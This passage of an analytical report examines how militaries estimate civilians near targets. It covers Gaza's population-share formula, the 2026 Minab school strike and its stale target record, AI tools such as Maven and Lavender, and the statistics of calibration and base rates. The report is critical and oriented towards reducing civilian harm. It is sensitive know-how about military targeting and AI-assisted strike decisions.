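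The estimates mattered because officers compared them with limits on civilian deaths. Fortune (2024), summarising the +972 investigation, reports that the military accepted as many as 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative. Suppose the limit is 20 and a building had 100 residents before the war. An estimate that 20% remain would put 20 people inside, exactly at the limit. If half had actually stayed, there would be 50.

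The Israeli military replied that it does not carry out strikes when the expected collateral damage is excessive in relation to the military advantage. This describes the legal rule correctly but doesn't address whether the estimate of expected damage was accurate.

Just Security argues that the method breached the duty to take feasible precautions. It expects the military to answer that better intelligence was not feasible early in the war, and that a rough statistic was better than no data. It accepts that this could be true of some strikes, perhaps many, but not that it justifies a general policy, because Israeli drones covered the whole territory around the clock and could observe any building within minutes. In an earlier Israeli case, a 2002 strike on the Hamas leader Salah Shehade killed 14 bystanders, and a government commission concluded that the attack might not have gone ahead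 if the military had put adequate resources into examining the expected harm.

+972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* (2025) reports that the method was still in use in the spring of 2025. Two intelligence sources said the system marked areas green when it estimated that no more than 20% of the population remained. A house of ten would then appear to hold two. One source said the entire part of Khan Younis they were working on was green, although many people were clearly still in their homes. In May a strike there hit the home of two doctors, killing nine of their ten children and fatally wounding the father. The military said it had targeted "suspects" and that Khan Younis had been evacuated.

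### Why "10 people" can mislead

Even if the share who stayed is exactly right, the method can mislead about a single building. Suppose eight families of five live in a block of flats, 40 people in all, and each family has a 25% chance of having stayed. On average, 40 × 0.25 = 10 people would have stayed, so the screen shows "10".

Families usually stay or leave together. If each family decides independently of the others, the chance that exactly *k* of the eight stayed is

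C(8, *k*) × 0.25^*k* × 0.75^(8 − *k*),

where C(8, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* families from eight. The chance that nobody stayed is 0.75⁸, or about 10%. For 20 or more people to be inside, at least four families must have stayed, and adding the probabilities for four to eight families gives about 11%. The chance of exactly 10 people is only 31%.

If the 40 people instead decide separately, each with a 25% chance of staying, the average is still 10, but the real number will almost always be close to it. The chance of an empty building falls to about 1 in 100,000, and the chance of 20 or more people to about 1 in 1,750. Grouping people into families of five raises the typical spread (the standard deviation) from 2.7 people to 6.1, a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

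The difference could change who approves the attack. Suppose the rules refer any strike that endangers 15 or more civilians to a higher headquarters. The screen would show an estimate of 10, which is below the limit, whether families move together or individuals decide separately. But the chance that at least 15 people are inside is 32% in the first case and 5% in the second.

The same conditions may also influence all the families. If one street has lost its water supply and the next has not, most families might leave the first and stay in the second. Suppose the sector's 25% is an average of two equally common kinds of street, one where each family has a 5% chance of staying and one where the chance is 45%. If nobody knows which kind of street the building is on, the average is again 10 people. But there is now a 34% chance that the building is empty and a 26% chance that it holds at least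 20 people. Looking at the building or even the street would tell the approver much more than a more precise average for the sector.

Statistical estimates of totals can be very accurate. According to Just Security, Allied statisticians in the Second World War used serial numbers from captured and damaged German tanks to estimate production at 246 a month. Conventional intelligence had put it at 1,400, and German records later showed 245. The total number of people in many buildings is also easier to estimate than the number in one. If there were 100 blocks like the one in the example and the 25% was right, they would probably hold between about 880 and 1,120 people in total. An officer could use that figure to plan food deliveries, but a commander deciding on a strike needs to know about one building.

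### When displaced people move in

The Gaza formula starts with a building's pre-war population and has no way to add newcomers, so its estimate can't exceed that population.

Suppose there is also a 30% chance that 20 displaced people have moved into the block of flats, whether or not the original families stayed. The average number of people inside rises from 10 to 16, but the formula still gives 10. The chance that 20 or more people are inside rises from 11.4% to about 38% (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.114). The table compares this with the other cases, including the one in which half of the people who stayed can't connect their phones.

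| What is really happening | Estimate on the screen | True average | Chance that nobody is there | Chance of 20 or more people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people decide separately | 10 | 10 | 0.001% | 0.06% |
| Eight families decide separately | 10 | 10 | 10% | 11% |
| Eight families, on one of two kinds of street | 10 | 10 | 34% | 26% |
| Eight families, and perhaps 20 displaced people | 10 | 16 | 7% | 38% |
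| Eight families, but half of those who stayed are offline | 10 | 20 | 0.4% | 64% |

The real number of civilians near a target can be much larger than the estimate. Human Rights Watch (2024) investigated the strike of 31 October 2023 on the Engineers' Building, near the Nuseirat refugee camp in central Gaza. Witnesses said that 350 or more people were staying there, including at least 150 who had fled homes elsewhere. Four munitions hit the building within about ten seconds, without warning, and killed 106 civilians. A formula based on pre-war residents would have left out the displaced people, even with no reduction for residents who had left.

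Displacement also links errors in neighbouring areas. When families leave one sector, the estimate for that sector correctly falls. But they often go to relatives or to a school, and the estimate for each building that takes them in stays too low. The harder an army presses people to leave, the more crowded the remaining shelters become and the less accurate their pre-war figures are.

Some researchers want software to assess whether an attack is proportional, as well as estimate the number of civilians. Maathuis and Scharringa's *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* describes a prototype that takes ratings such as "low" injury and "high" death, along with a rating of military advantage, and classifies an attack as proportional or disproportional. The prototype gave the expected answer 72% of the time, or 64% when the harm included psychological damage. Even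 an accurate version would hide how likely different civilian counts are, which is what the approver most needs to see. A "proportional" verdict would look the same whether the building almost certainly held 10 people or had a one-in-three chance of being empty and a one-in-four chance of holding 20.

### Comparisons with what investigators found on the ground

The best test would be to compare the forecasts for many strikes with careful counts of the dead and injured from those same strikes. Militaries seldom publish their forecasts, so most outside investigators have had to compare official casualty counts with their own.

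Khan and Gopal (2017) visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq and interviewed witnesses and survivors for *The Uncounted*, a New York Times Magazine investigation. They gave the American-led coalition the locations of 103 strikes in three areas to check against its records. One in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, roughly 31 times the rate of about one in 157 implied by the coalition's own figures. The three areas may not have been typical of the whole air campaign, but that alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

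Khan later obtained more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria and visited more than 100 of the sites. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021), an article in The New York Times, reports that the military attributed only 4% of its cases to mistaking civilians for fighters. At the sites Khan visited, such mistakes were a major factor in 17% of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries.

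Misidentification affects forecasts because a collateral damage estimate covers only people the attacker regards as civilians. If analysts mistake a family for a group of fighters, they will leave the family out of the estimate, and an accurate weapon will hit the family as intended. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) says that precision-guided weapons have "no value in mitigating civilian harm" in such cases.

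Lewis and Ilachinski work at CNA, an American research organisation that has studied civilian casualties for the US military. In a 2023 summary, CNA describes an analysis of more than 2,000 real incidents over 20 years. The analysts identified 12 ways in which civilians came to harm, and every incident involved at least one of them. In most incidents, forces knew too little about the civilian surroundings. They had failed to notice civilians near the target, mistaken civilians for fighters, or not recognised humanitarian work. The dataset contains only incidents in which civilians were harmed, so it can't show how often forecasts are wrong overall, but it suggests that better information about people would prevent more harm than better blast models.

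In 2025, +972 Magazine reported that the number of civilians killed at one bombed school in Gaza was three times the number the military had estimated were there. This is a single case that depends on confidential sources, but an estimate of the people present should never be lower than the number killed.

The Israeli military could have tested its method on a much larger scale. According to Just Security, it rarely tried to count the civilians killed, even when it reviewed a strike, so its officers could not tell whether the formula worked. Just Security proposes that forces feed such counts back into the formula, broken down by type of building and weapon. Defense Daily quotes a similar argument that comparing the American method's forecasts with actual casualties would give commanders more freedom to act where the method overestimated, and could allow recalibration where it underestimated.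 Forces would need to investigate strikes with low forecasts as carefully as those with high ones, or they would miss cases where they had wrongly expected nobody to be there.

### Alerts for civilians the estimate missed

Even a well-tested estimate will go out of date while an aircraft is on its way. Lewis and Ilachinski propose software that keeps checking for signs that the estimate is wrong:

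- An alert for transient civilians would use object recognition to monitor the area around the target and warn the crew if more people appear. Crews can become fixed on the target and miss someone walking towards it.
- An alert for changes would compare the images behind the collateral damage estimate with new ones taken just before the attack. Extra vehicles beside a building, for example, could be a sign that people have moved in.
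- An alert for mistaken tracking would warn that the vehicle now on the screen is not the one the crew was following earlier, because a civilian vehicle has taken its place.
- An alert for protected symbols would look for signs such as a red cross or red crescent. Many modern sensors use infrared, which makes coloured symbols harder for people to see.

The alert for transient civilians would cover unexpected passers-by, whom the Joint Chiefs acknowledge their method leaves out. The alert for changes would help with displaced families only if they leave a trace outside. A camera can detect a new row of parked cars, but it might miss 20 people who arrived on foot at night and stayed indoors. A screen without an alert therefore shouldn't reassure the approver much unless it also shows what the sensors could and couldn't detect.

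Interpreting a protected symbol also takes human judgement. Lewis and Ilachinski note that a hospital can lose its protection and that a fighter can misuse a red cross to deter an attack. They still see the alert as a backup for when crews overlook a symbol, and they report that the Australian armed forces have shown its usefulness in field experiments. The other three are proposals based on existing techniques. Lewis and Ilachinski also reviewed a fatal incident in Afghanistan and concluded that such tools might have helped to avert it, but reviewing one known incident can't show how often the alerts would miss civilians or give false alarms.

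CNA also describes a way to give the software better information. The US Agency for International Development was leading work on the Human Security Information System, which would let aid groups and others report the locations of hospitals, cultural sites and humanitarian activities in a standard format. Military systems could import the reports directly, and a tamper-resistant record would show who had reported what. Aid groups often know where displaced families are sheltering, so their reports could alert an analyst to these families before any camera detected signs of them.

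## Old and missing data, and the strike on the Minab school

An estimate of how many people are in a building usually starts from a record of what the building is for. If that record is wrong, careful calculation won't correct the estimate. On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the war with Iran, American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, apparently because the American target record still described the building as part of a naval base. More than 150 people died, about 120 of them children. Commercial satellite images, online listings and an American analyst's note could each have corrected the record.

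### The building and the strike

The Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School building was once inside a compound of the naval branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) uses satellite images to trace how it was separated from the base. In October 2013 the building was behind the compound's guarded outer wall. By October 2016 new walls separated it from the base, it had three gates of its own, and two guard posts had been removed. Images from 2017 and 2018 show painted walls and grounds like those of other schools in the area. An image from 1 December 2025 shows people in front of the building.

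The base next door remained a military site and a lawful target. The nearest structure hit there was about 74 metres from the school.

American and Israeli strikes across Iran began at 9.45 that morning, a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. A Minab resident told Amnesty International that staff began phoning parents around 10. The authorities announced the closure of all schools about 15 minutes later, but many pupils came from villages outside the city and were still waiting for a car. A satellite image taken at 10.23 shows the school undamaged. The provincial governor said the school was struck at 10.45.

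A United Nations fact-finding mission later concluded that two munitions hit the school a short time apart. The second struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first explosion, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), an activist outlet's article that quotes the mission's report at length. Press accounts differ on the details, and some describe three missiles.

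Death tolls differ too. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 dead and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) at least 175. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, but Amnesty International quotes the Iranian authorities as giving a total of 168, so someone may have mistaken the total for a count of children. Later counts are lower and agree closely. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. These figures are probably more accurate, because investigators had time to identify the dead. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how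 the research group spent months recording victims' names and ages.

### How the record stayed wrong

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies military intelligence to American commanders, still classified the building as part of the base. According to *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, officers at Central Command reportedly used that classification to produce coordinates without checking it against current images.

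The official target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on staff to enter changes by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the Minab site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official database, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database.

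The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the military had used seven-year-old images. If that is right, the images dated from about 2019, roughly three years after the new walls went up, and should already have shown a school. Their age therefore can't fully explain the mistake. The judgement about the building's use was older than the images, and a display that gave only the date of the latest image would have made the record look more current than it was.

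In the days before the war, analysts worked under pressure to update thousands of records and could not finish. CNN reported in July that they gave priority to moving targets, which forces were likely to strike first, and to sites that threatened American troops. They ranked fixed facilities lower, and some of those records were more than ten years old. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*, which retells CNN's report, includes the base beside the school among them. That ranking could have worked if commanders had also left the unchecked sites until later, but missiles hit Minab about an hour into the campaign.

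CNN's three anonymous sources said that both MIDB and MARS displayed warnings that such records needed checking before use. Targets needed a senior officer's approval to go on a strike list, and senior officers approved the lists despite the warnings, to "speed things up". Two of the sources said that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. Central Command declined to comment. As CNN described them, the warnings concerned the age of the intelligence, not the possibility that the building was a school.

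Other safeguards were weak or optional. American doctrine includes target vetting, in which analysts check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but commanders don't have to request it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether anyone requested formal vetting.

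Defense Secretary Hegseth's cuts had also reduced Central Command's staff for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He still saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

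### Two accounts of AI's part

Less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti reported that people were to blame. His sources said that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. The school even appeared in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than a human-led system. He also wrote that the military mainly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base was a fixed site that the military had known about for years.

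In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review had a different emphasis, listing over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven cut the work of building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

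There is little evidence on whether Maven recommended the school itself. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the military relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both statements describe the campaign as a whole and don't show how the school got onto a strike list. Just Security reports that officials thought an AI-assisted mapping tool was unlikely to have caused the error.

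The two accounts are compatible. People left the wrong classification in the database, and Maven may then have made it less likely that anyone would question it. Just Security warns that such a system can give an old error "a false aura of analytical confidence". Albergotti is probably right that software could have found the school, but it would have had to run that check, and staff would have needed to know whether it did. If Maven never compared the record with newer evidence, the lack of a warning was not evidence about the building, but staff who thought Maven did make that comparison could easily have been reassured.

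### What the investigations have found

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Within a week of the strike, the military had finished the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. Defense Intelligence Agency analysts would normally then have examined all the relevant images and intelligence, but commanders had not ordered that review by early July, CNN reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (Egypt Independent, 2026). An American official told CNN that a separate, independent inquiry was meant to replace the review, but one of CNN's sources said both could have gone ahead together.

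The independent inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April. The official blamed the later delay on the need to examine failures that went back years. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reported that members of Congress demanded publication in July. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays an October Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the inquiry's report to be released before the 3 November elections, although it had been nearly finished for months. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.

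The secrecy may also have affected later strikes. CNN's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the people involved had told investigators, although that information could have helped commanders still attacking targets in Iran avoid similar mistakes.

The fullest official findings so far come from the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which published its report in September. Its investigators studied satellite images, videos and weapon remains, and interviewed 73 people for the report, which also covers Iran's violent repression of protesters. They concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a missile that was aimed at the base and strayed. They found no evidence of military use of the school. Shalev reports that they wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

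Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the mission also found that the United States had relied on insufficiently verified information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Most press accounts leave out this intelligence. Both this finding and the reports of an outdated record could be true. A recent tip about a person can make an old classification of a building look current, even though the tip adds little evidence about the building's use.

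### Legal assessments of the strike

Just Security considers the attack on a functioning school a breach of the principle of distinction, unless those responsible believed, reasonably and in good faith, that it was a military target, which is enough under the American approach. Failing to do everything feasible to verify the target is a separate breach. Minab was a fixed site, unclassified images showed its change of use, and the planners were not responding to a sudden threat. In its March statement *Iran*, Human Rights Watch likewise treats the reported use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

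US commanders could have postponed striking an unchecked fixed target, even if analysts had too little time to update thousands of records, as the Pentagon could argue. Feasibility does depend on time, but the United States took part in choosing when the war would start, and its commanders chose what to strike on the first morning. Waiting to strike a fixed target would have sacrificed much less military advantage than waiting to strike a missile launcher that was about to fire.

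The ordinary safeguards could not make up for the wrong classification. If planners thought the building was an empty military facility, the strike would have passed a proportionality test, and a lawyer reviewing the same file would have seen nothing wrong.

Just Security also argues that if anyone learned in the minutes between impacts that children were inside, the duty to cancel or suspend an attack required them to stop any later missile they still could. If the missiles followed a fixed programme and nobody checked the results in between, Just Security thinks that may itself have breached the duty of constant care.

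Iran had duties as well. Amnesty International says the Iranian authorities should not have located a school beside a military compound. Their failure doesn't release an attacker from the duty to verify.

The main disagreement is over whether the strike was a war crime. Just Security argues that it probably was not, on the facts known after the preliminary inquiry. It applies the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, under which the crime of attacking civilian objects requires intent and knowledge. An officer who wrongly believes that a school is a naval building does not intend to attack a school. Just Security considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge, because a prosecutor would need to show only that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it.

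The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It said the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so it doesn't require anyone to have known the building was a school.

The warnings that CNN described could matter a great deal to the question of criminal responsibility. Just Security argued that commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible without evidence that someone had specifically warned them of the misclassification. A notice that a record needs checking is less specific than that, but it could help show that they knew of a risk. How large a risk would depend on the notice's wording. "Nobody has confirmed this building's use since 2013" would be much harder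 to dismiss than "Record due for review", which might describe a clerical backlog.

### Four kinds of data gap

The reports on Minab describe several problems with the data, and each needs a different check. A single label such as "low confidence" would hide the differences between these problems.

- **Stale data** was once correct but may no longer be. A system should give the date when someone last confirmed the building's use, separately from the date of the newest image, and estimate how likely the use is to have changed since then. The remedy is a new observation that addresses what the building is for.
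- **Unlinked data** exists somewhere in the organisation but does not reach the people who need it, like the analyst's note from 2019. Software cannot display a note it has no access to, but it can list the databases it searched and the relevant ones it could not reach. An analyst can then search those by hand, which may take minutes, whereas a new drone flight may take hours.
- **Contradictory data** contains evidence for incompatible conclusions, such as a "military" classification and a photograph of a playground. A system should display both with their sources and dates, mark the target's status as disputed, and send the case to someone who can resolve it.
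- **Data that nobody looked for** leaves a blank that is easy to mistake for good news. "No civilians reported" might follow a week of observation or no observation at all. The display should read "not checked" if nobody has looked, and give the available checks and how long each would take.

Averaging is a particularly bad way to handle contradictory sources. Suppose a building is 95% likely to be military according to an old file but 15% likely according to a new image. The two sources probably describe different periods, so the newer one should count for much more. Averaging them gives 55%, which looks like ordinary uncertainty. Matching records can also mislead, because if one database copied its entry from another, the two records are only one piece of evidence.

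One kind of gap can cause another. At Minab, the official record was stale because the note was not linked to it. Connecting the two systems without deciding how to handle conflicts would have made the record contradictory, which is an improvement only if the approver can see the conflict.

### How quickly records go out of date

A date helps an approver more if it comes with an estimate of how often sites change use. If 3% of military sites changed use each year (an invented figure), the chance that a site had not changed would be 97% after one year, about 94% after two (0.97 × 0.97), and about 74% after ten (0.97¹⁰).

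So if a force has 1,000 records that were all correct ten years ago, about 260 are now wrong. Some of those sites will have changed from one military use to another, and others will have become homes, shops or schools. This assumes that the rate stays constant and that no site changes back to its original use.

The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Age of record | Still right if 1% change each year | Still right if 3% change each year | Still right if 5% change each year |
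|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 4 years | 96% | 89% | 81% |
| 10 years | 90% | 74% | 60% |

A force can measure how quickly its records go out of date by rechecking a random sample of old ones. If 52 out of 200 ten-year-old records are wrong, that is 26%, which fits a rate of about 3% a year. The sample has to be random because analysts who recheck only suspicious records will overestimate the rate. The rate should also differ by type of site. A building on the edge of a base in a growing town is probably more likely to change use than a missile silo in the desert.

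A confidence score should also fall as the record it depends on gets older. If an analyst was 95% sure of a classification ten years ago, the chance that it was right then and has stayed right is 0.95 × 0.74, or about 70%. A screen that still displays 95% shows the analyst's original confidence without accounting for possible changes since then.

### What it means to see nobody

Fresh surveillance can correct an old record, but a sensor that detects no civilians does not prove that a building is empty. Suppose there is a 40% chance that civilians are in a building, and a sensor detects them half the time if they are there and never reports civilians who aren't. If it looks once and detects nobody, there is still a 25% chance that civilians are inside.

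It helps to imagine 100 such buildings. Civilians are in 40 of them, and the sensor detects them in 20 and misses them in the other 20. It also detects nobody in the 60 empty buildings. That makes 80 buildings where it detects nobody, and civilians are in 20 of those. The remaining chance of civilian presence is 20 in 80, or 25%. As a formula:

(0.40 × 0.50) ÷ (0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60) = 0.25.

The look lowered the chance from 40% to 25%, but an approver who sees "no civilians detected" on a screen could easily assume it is close to zero. With a sensor that detects civilians 90% of the time, the remaining chance would be about 6%. If the sensor cannot see through the roof and everyone is indoors, the look provides no information and the chance stays at 40%.

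Looking again helps only if the sensor might detect people it missed before. If each look has an independent 50% chance of detecting people, the chance of civilian presence falls to about 14% after a second look with no detection, 8% after a third and 4% after a fourth. But suppose the sensor always detects people outdoors and never detects them indoors, and that the civilians in half of the occupied buildings stay indoors throughout. The first look still lowers the chance to 25%, but further looks don't change it. To learn more, someone would have to use another source, such as a phone call to a local aid worker.

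The day and time of an image matter for the same reason. A school playground is empty at night and on Fridays, so even a recent, sharp photograph taken on a Friday is weak evidence of how the building is used. Amnesty International's evidence that people were using the Minab site included images captured on school days. An approver therefore needs to know when the sensor recorded the site and for how long.

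### Searching for protected places near a target

Software checks a proposed target against the no-strike list by drawing a circle around the target and looking up every listed place inside. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Palantir's version, the Collateral Concern Check Framework. The framework always searches the global no-strike list. The user decides which other data to add, how wide to make the circle, and how many times to repeat the search as planning continues.

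Each choice can produce a false all-clear. A search within 50 metres of the nearest structure hit in the Minab base would have missed the school, which was 74 metres away, even with a perfect list. A wider search would have found the school only if it was on the list. If a no-strike list and a target database are based on the same old records, a building wrongly classed as military in the database will probably be missing from the list. The search would then miss the building and seem to confirm the mistake.

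A list that returns no match is like a sensor that detects nobody. Suppose 10% of proposed targets have a protected place within the search radius, and the list contains 70% of those places. Out of 1,000 targets, the search finds a protected place near 70 and misses one, such as a school or clinic, near 30. It returns no match for 930 targets, so about 3% of the targets that pass still have a protected place nearby. That share will rise as displaced families move into unlisted buildings.

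Palantir's engineers acknowledge that no-strike data can be out of date and suggest adding phone locations, photographs from social media and reports from aid groups. The company's optional AI tool scans such material for signs of civilians, and a targeting officer confirms or rejects each finding. This is Palantir's description of its own product, and it gives no figures for how many protected places the tool finds or misses. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. That check might have been enough to flag the Minab school, which had been online for years.

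The retired American general David Deptula welcomes such tools for campaigns like the one in Afghanistan but thinks they would not apply to a war with China, where forces might attack thousands of targets a day and the most important ones would be far from civilians. The Iran campaign does not fit that division neatly, because it involved more than 1,000 targets on the first day and one of them was in a residential neighbourhood. When people have too little time to look at every site, an automatic search may be the only check that covers them all, so its result has to include the search's limits. If the result reads "No match within 200 metres; local list last updated in 2021; public maps not searched" instead of just "Clear", the approver can see what to check next.

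## What a confidence score does and does not mean

Approvers can misread a confidence score. If a screen shows "military lorry, 0.92", most people would assume that 92 out of 100 labels with that score are right. The way the software works does not guarantee this, so someone has to check by comparing its scores with known outcomes, in conditions like those in which the force will use it.

### How a classifier produces a score

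A classifier is software that sorts things into categories. Developers train it on many examples with the right answers attached, and the training adjusts its internal weights until its answers mostly match. Suppose a simple classifier judges from aerial images whether people are living in a building. It starts each building at −2, because most buildings in its training images were empty. It adds 1.5 if there is washing on the roof and another 1.5 if there are cars outside, so a building with both has a total of 1. The classifier turns this total, *z*, into a number between 0 and 1:

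score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*z*).

A total of 1 gives a score of 0.73. Modern image classifiers have millions of weights and learn from data which features matter, but their last step is usually much like this one.

Suppose training had doubled every number, including the starting point. The same building would have a total of 2 and a score of 0.88. The buildings would stay in the same order, and the same ones would score above 0.5, so a user who treats 0.5 as the dividing line would make the same mistakes. But 0.73 and 0.88 can't both be the share of such buildings that have people in them. Large classifiers are often overconfident. Once they get nearly all their training examples right, training can still favour larger weights, which push the scores towards 0 or 1.

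A classifier can choose only from the categories its developers gave it, and its scores for those categories usually add up to 1. If it learned only "army lorry" and "civilian car", it has to put an ambulance into one of the two. It may score the ambulance 0.92 for "army lorry" because the ambulance looks even less like a car.

### Measuring calibration

Testers check scores with a reliability table, which groups past cases with similar scores and shows how often the predicted condition was true in each group. In this invented example, a system scored 100 buildings for civilian presence, and investigators later established who was inside.

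| Score for civilian presence | Buildings | Buildings with civilians inside | Actual share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 10 | 20% | 10 points |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points |
| 90% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 20 points |

Expected calibration error is the average gap, with each row weighted by its share of the cases:

(0.50 × 0.10) + (0.20 × 0) + (0.30 × 0.20) = 0.11.

The scores are therefore wrong by 11 percentage points on average. This average doesn't show whether the scores are too low or too high, which matters a great deal to civilians. In the top row, the scores imply that five buildings have people in them, but ten do. Commanders are most likely to approve attacks on buildings with low scores, so that gap is more dangerous than the larger one in the bottom row, where the scores overestimate civilian presence.

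An average can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose half of the buildings in the 50% row are in a town full of displaced families, where nine out of ten buildings have civilians inside, and the other half are in an evacuated village, where one in ten does. Civilians are in half of the row's buildings overall, which matches the score, but 50% is far too low for the town and far too high for the village. Testers can find such errors only by making a separate table for each kind of place.

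The Brier score measures the error in each case instead of each group. It squares the difference between the score and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if civilians were inside and 0 if not, and then takes the average. A building with a score of 10% adds (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 if it turns out to have civilians inside, but only 0.10² = 0.01 if it is empty. The rows add up as follows:

- 10% row: (10 × 0.81) + (40 × 0.01) = 8.5
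- 50% row: 20 × 0.25 = 5.0
- 90% row: (21 × 0.01) + (9 × 0.81) = 7.5

The total is 21, so the Brier score for 100 buildings is 0.21. A perfect system would get 0, and one that always gave 50% would get 0.25. The 19 buildings where the system was confident but wrong account for nearly three quarters of the total.

### Why good calibration is not enough

Civilians were inside 41 of the 100 buildings. A system that gave every building a score of 41% would have a calibration error of zero, but it would not help distinguish buildings with civilians inside from those without. Its Brier score would be 0.41 × 0.59, or about 0.24, which is worse than the 0.21 of the badly calibrated system. The population formula reportedly used in Gaza had the same weakness, because it applied one percentage to every building in a sector.

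Testers could correct the first system by relabelling its three scores as 20%, 50% and 70%. Its calibration error on these buildings would fall to zero, but its Brier score would fall only from 0.21 to about 0.19, because relabelling adds no evidence about any building. To lower it much further, the system would need information that distinguishes between buildings in the same row, such as a recent report from someone who has been inside.

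### When members of a group are rare

Errors that look small can affect many people if a system searches a large population for a small group. Suppose one person in 50 belongs to an armed group. A system catches 90% of the members and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, there are 200 members, and the system flags 180 of them. It also flags 98 of the 9,800 others. So of the 278 people it flags, 180 are members, or about 65%. As a formula:

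(0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.65.

More than a third of the flagged people are not members, although the system clears 99% of non-members. The share of members in the population, which statisticians call the base rate, affects the result as much as the quality of the software does:

| Members in the population | Members flagged, per 10,000 people | Others flagged, per 10,000 people | Share of flagged people who are members |
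|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1 in 50 | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 1 in 500 | 18 | 100 | 15% |

A force that tests its system in a district where the group is strong may therefore find that nine out of ten flags are right. If it then uses the system across a whole territory, most of the flags could be wrong even though the software hasn't changed.

### Lavender's ratings and its 90%

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) is the most detailed public account of a system that scores people. It relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. Officers chose the cut-off above which a person became a potential target. One officer said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people.

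A rating of 80 probably did not mean an 80% chance of membership. Human Rights Watch examined a 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, and believes the tool he described was either Lavender or built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, meaning it learned from a list of suspected members and a much larger set of people whose status was unknown. Human Rights Watch says this method involves a lot of guesswork.

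In a simple version of the method, developers turn the model's score into a probability of membership by dividing it by the share of members the military already knows. They have to guess that share, because nobody can count the unknown members. If the military knows one in four members, and the known ones are typical, a model that learns to separate known members from everyone else will give even someone who is certainly a member a score of only 25%. This is because three out of four people like him are in the "everyone else" group. Dividing by 25% turns a score of 20% into a probability of 80%. But if the military actually knows half of the members, the right probability is 40%.

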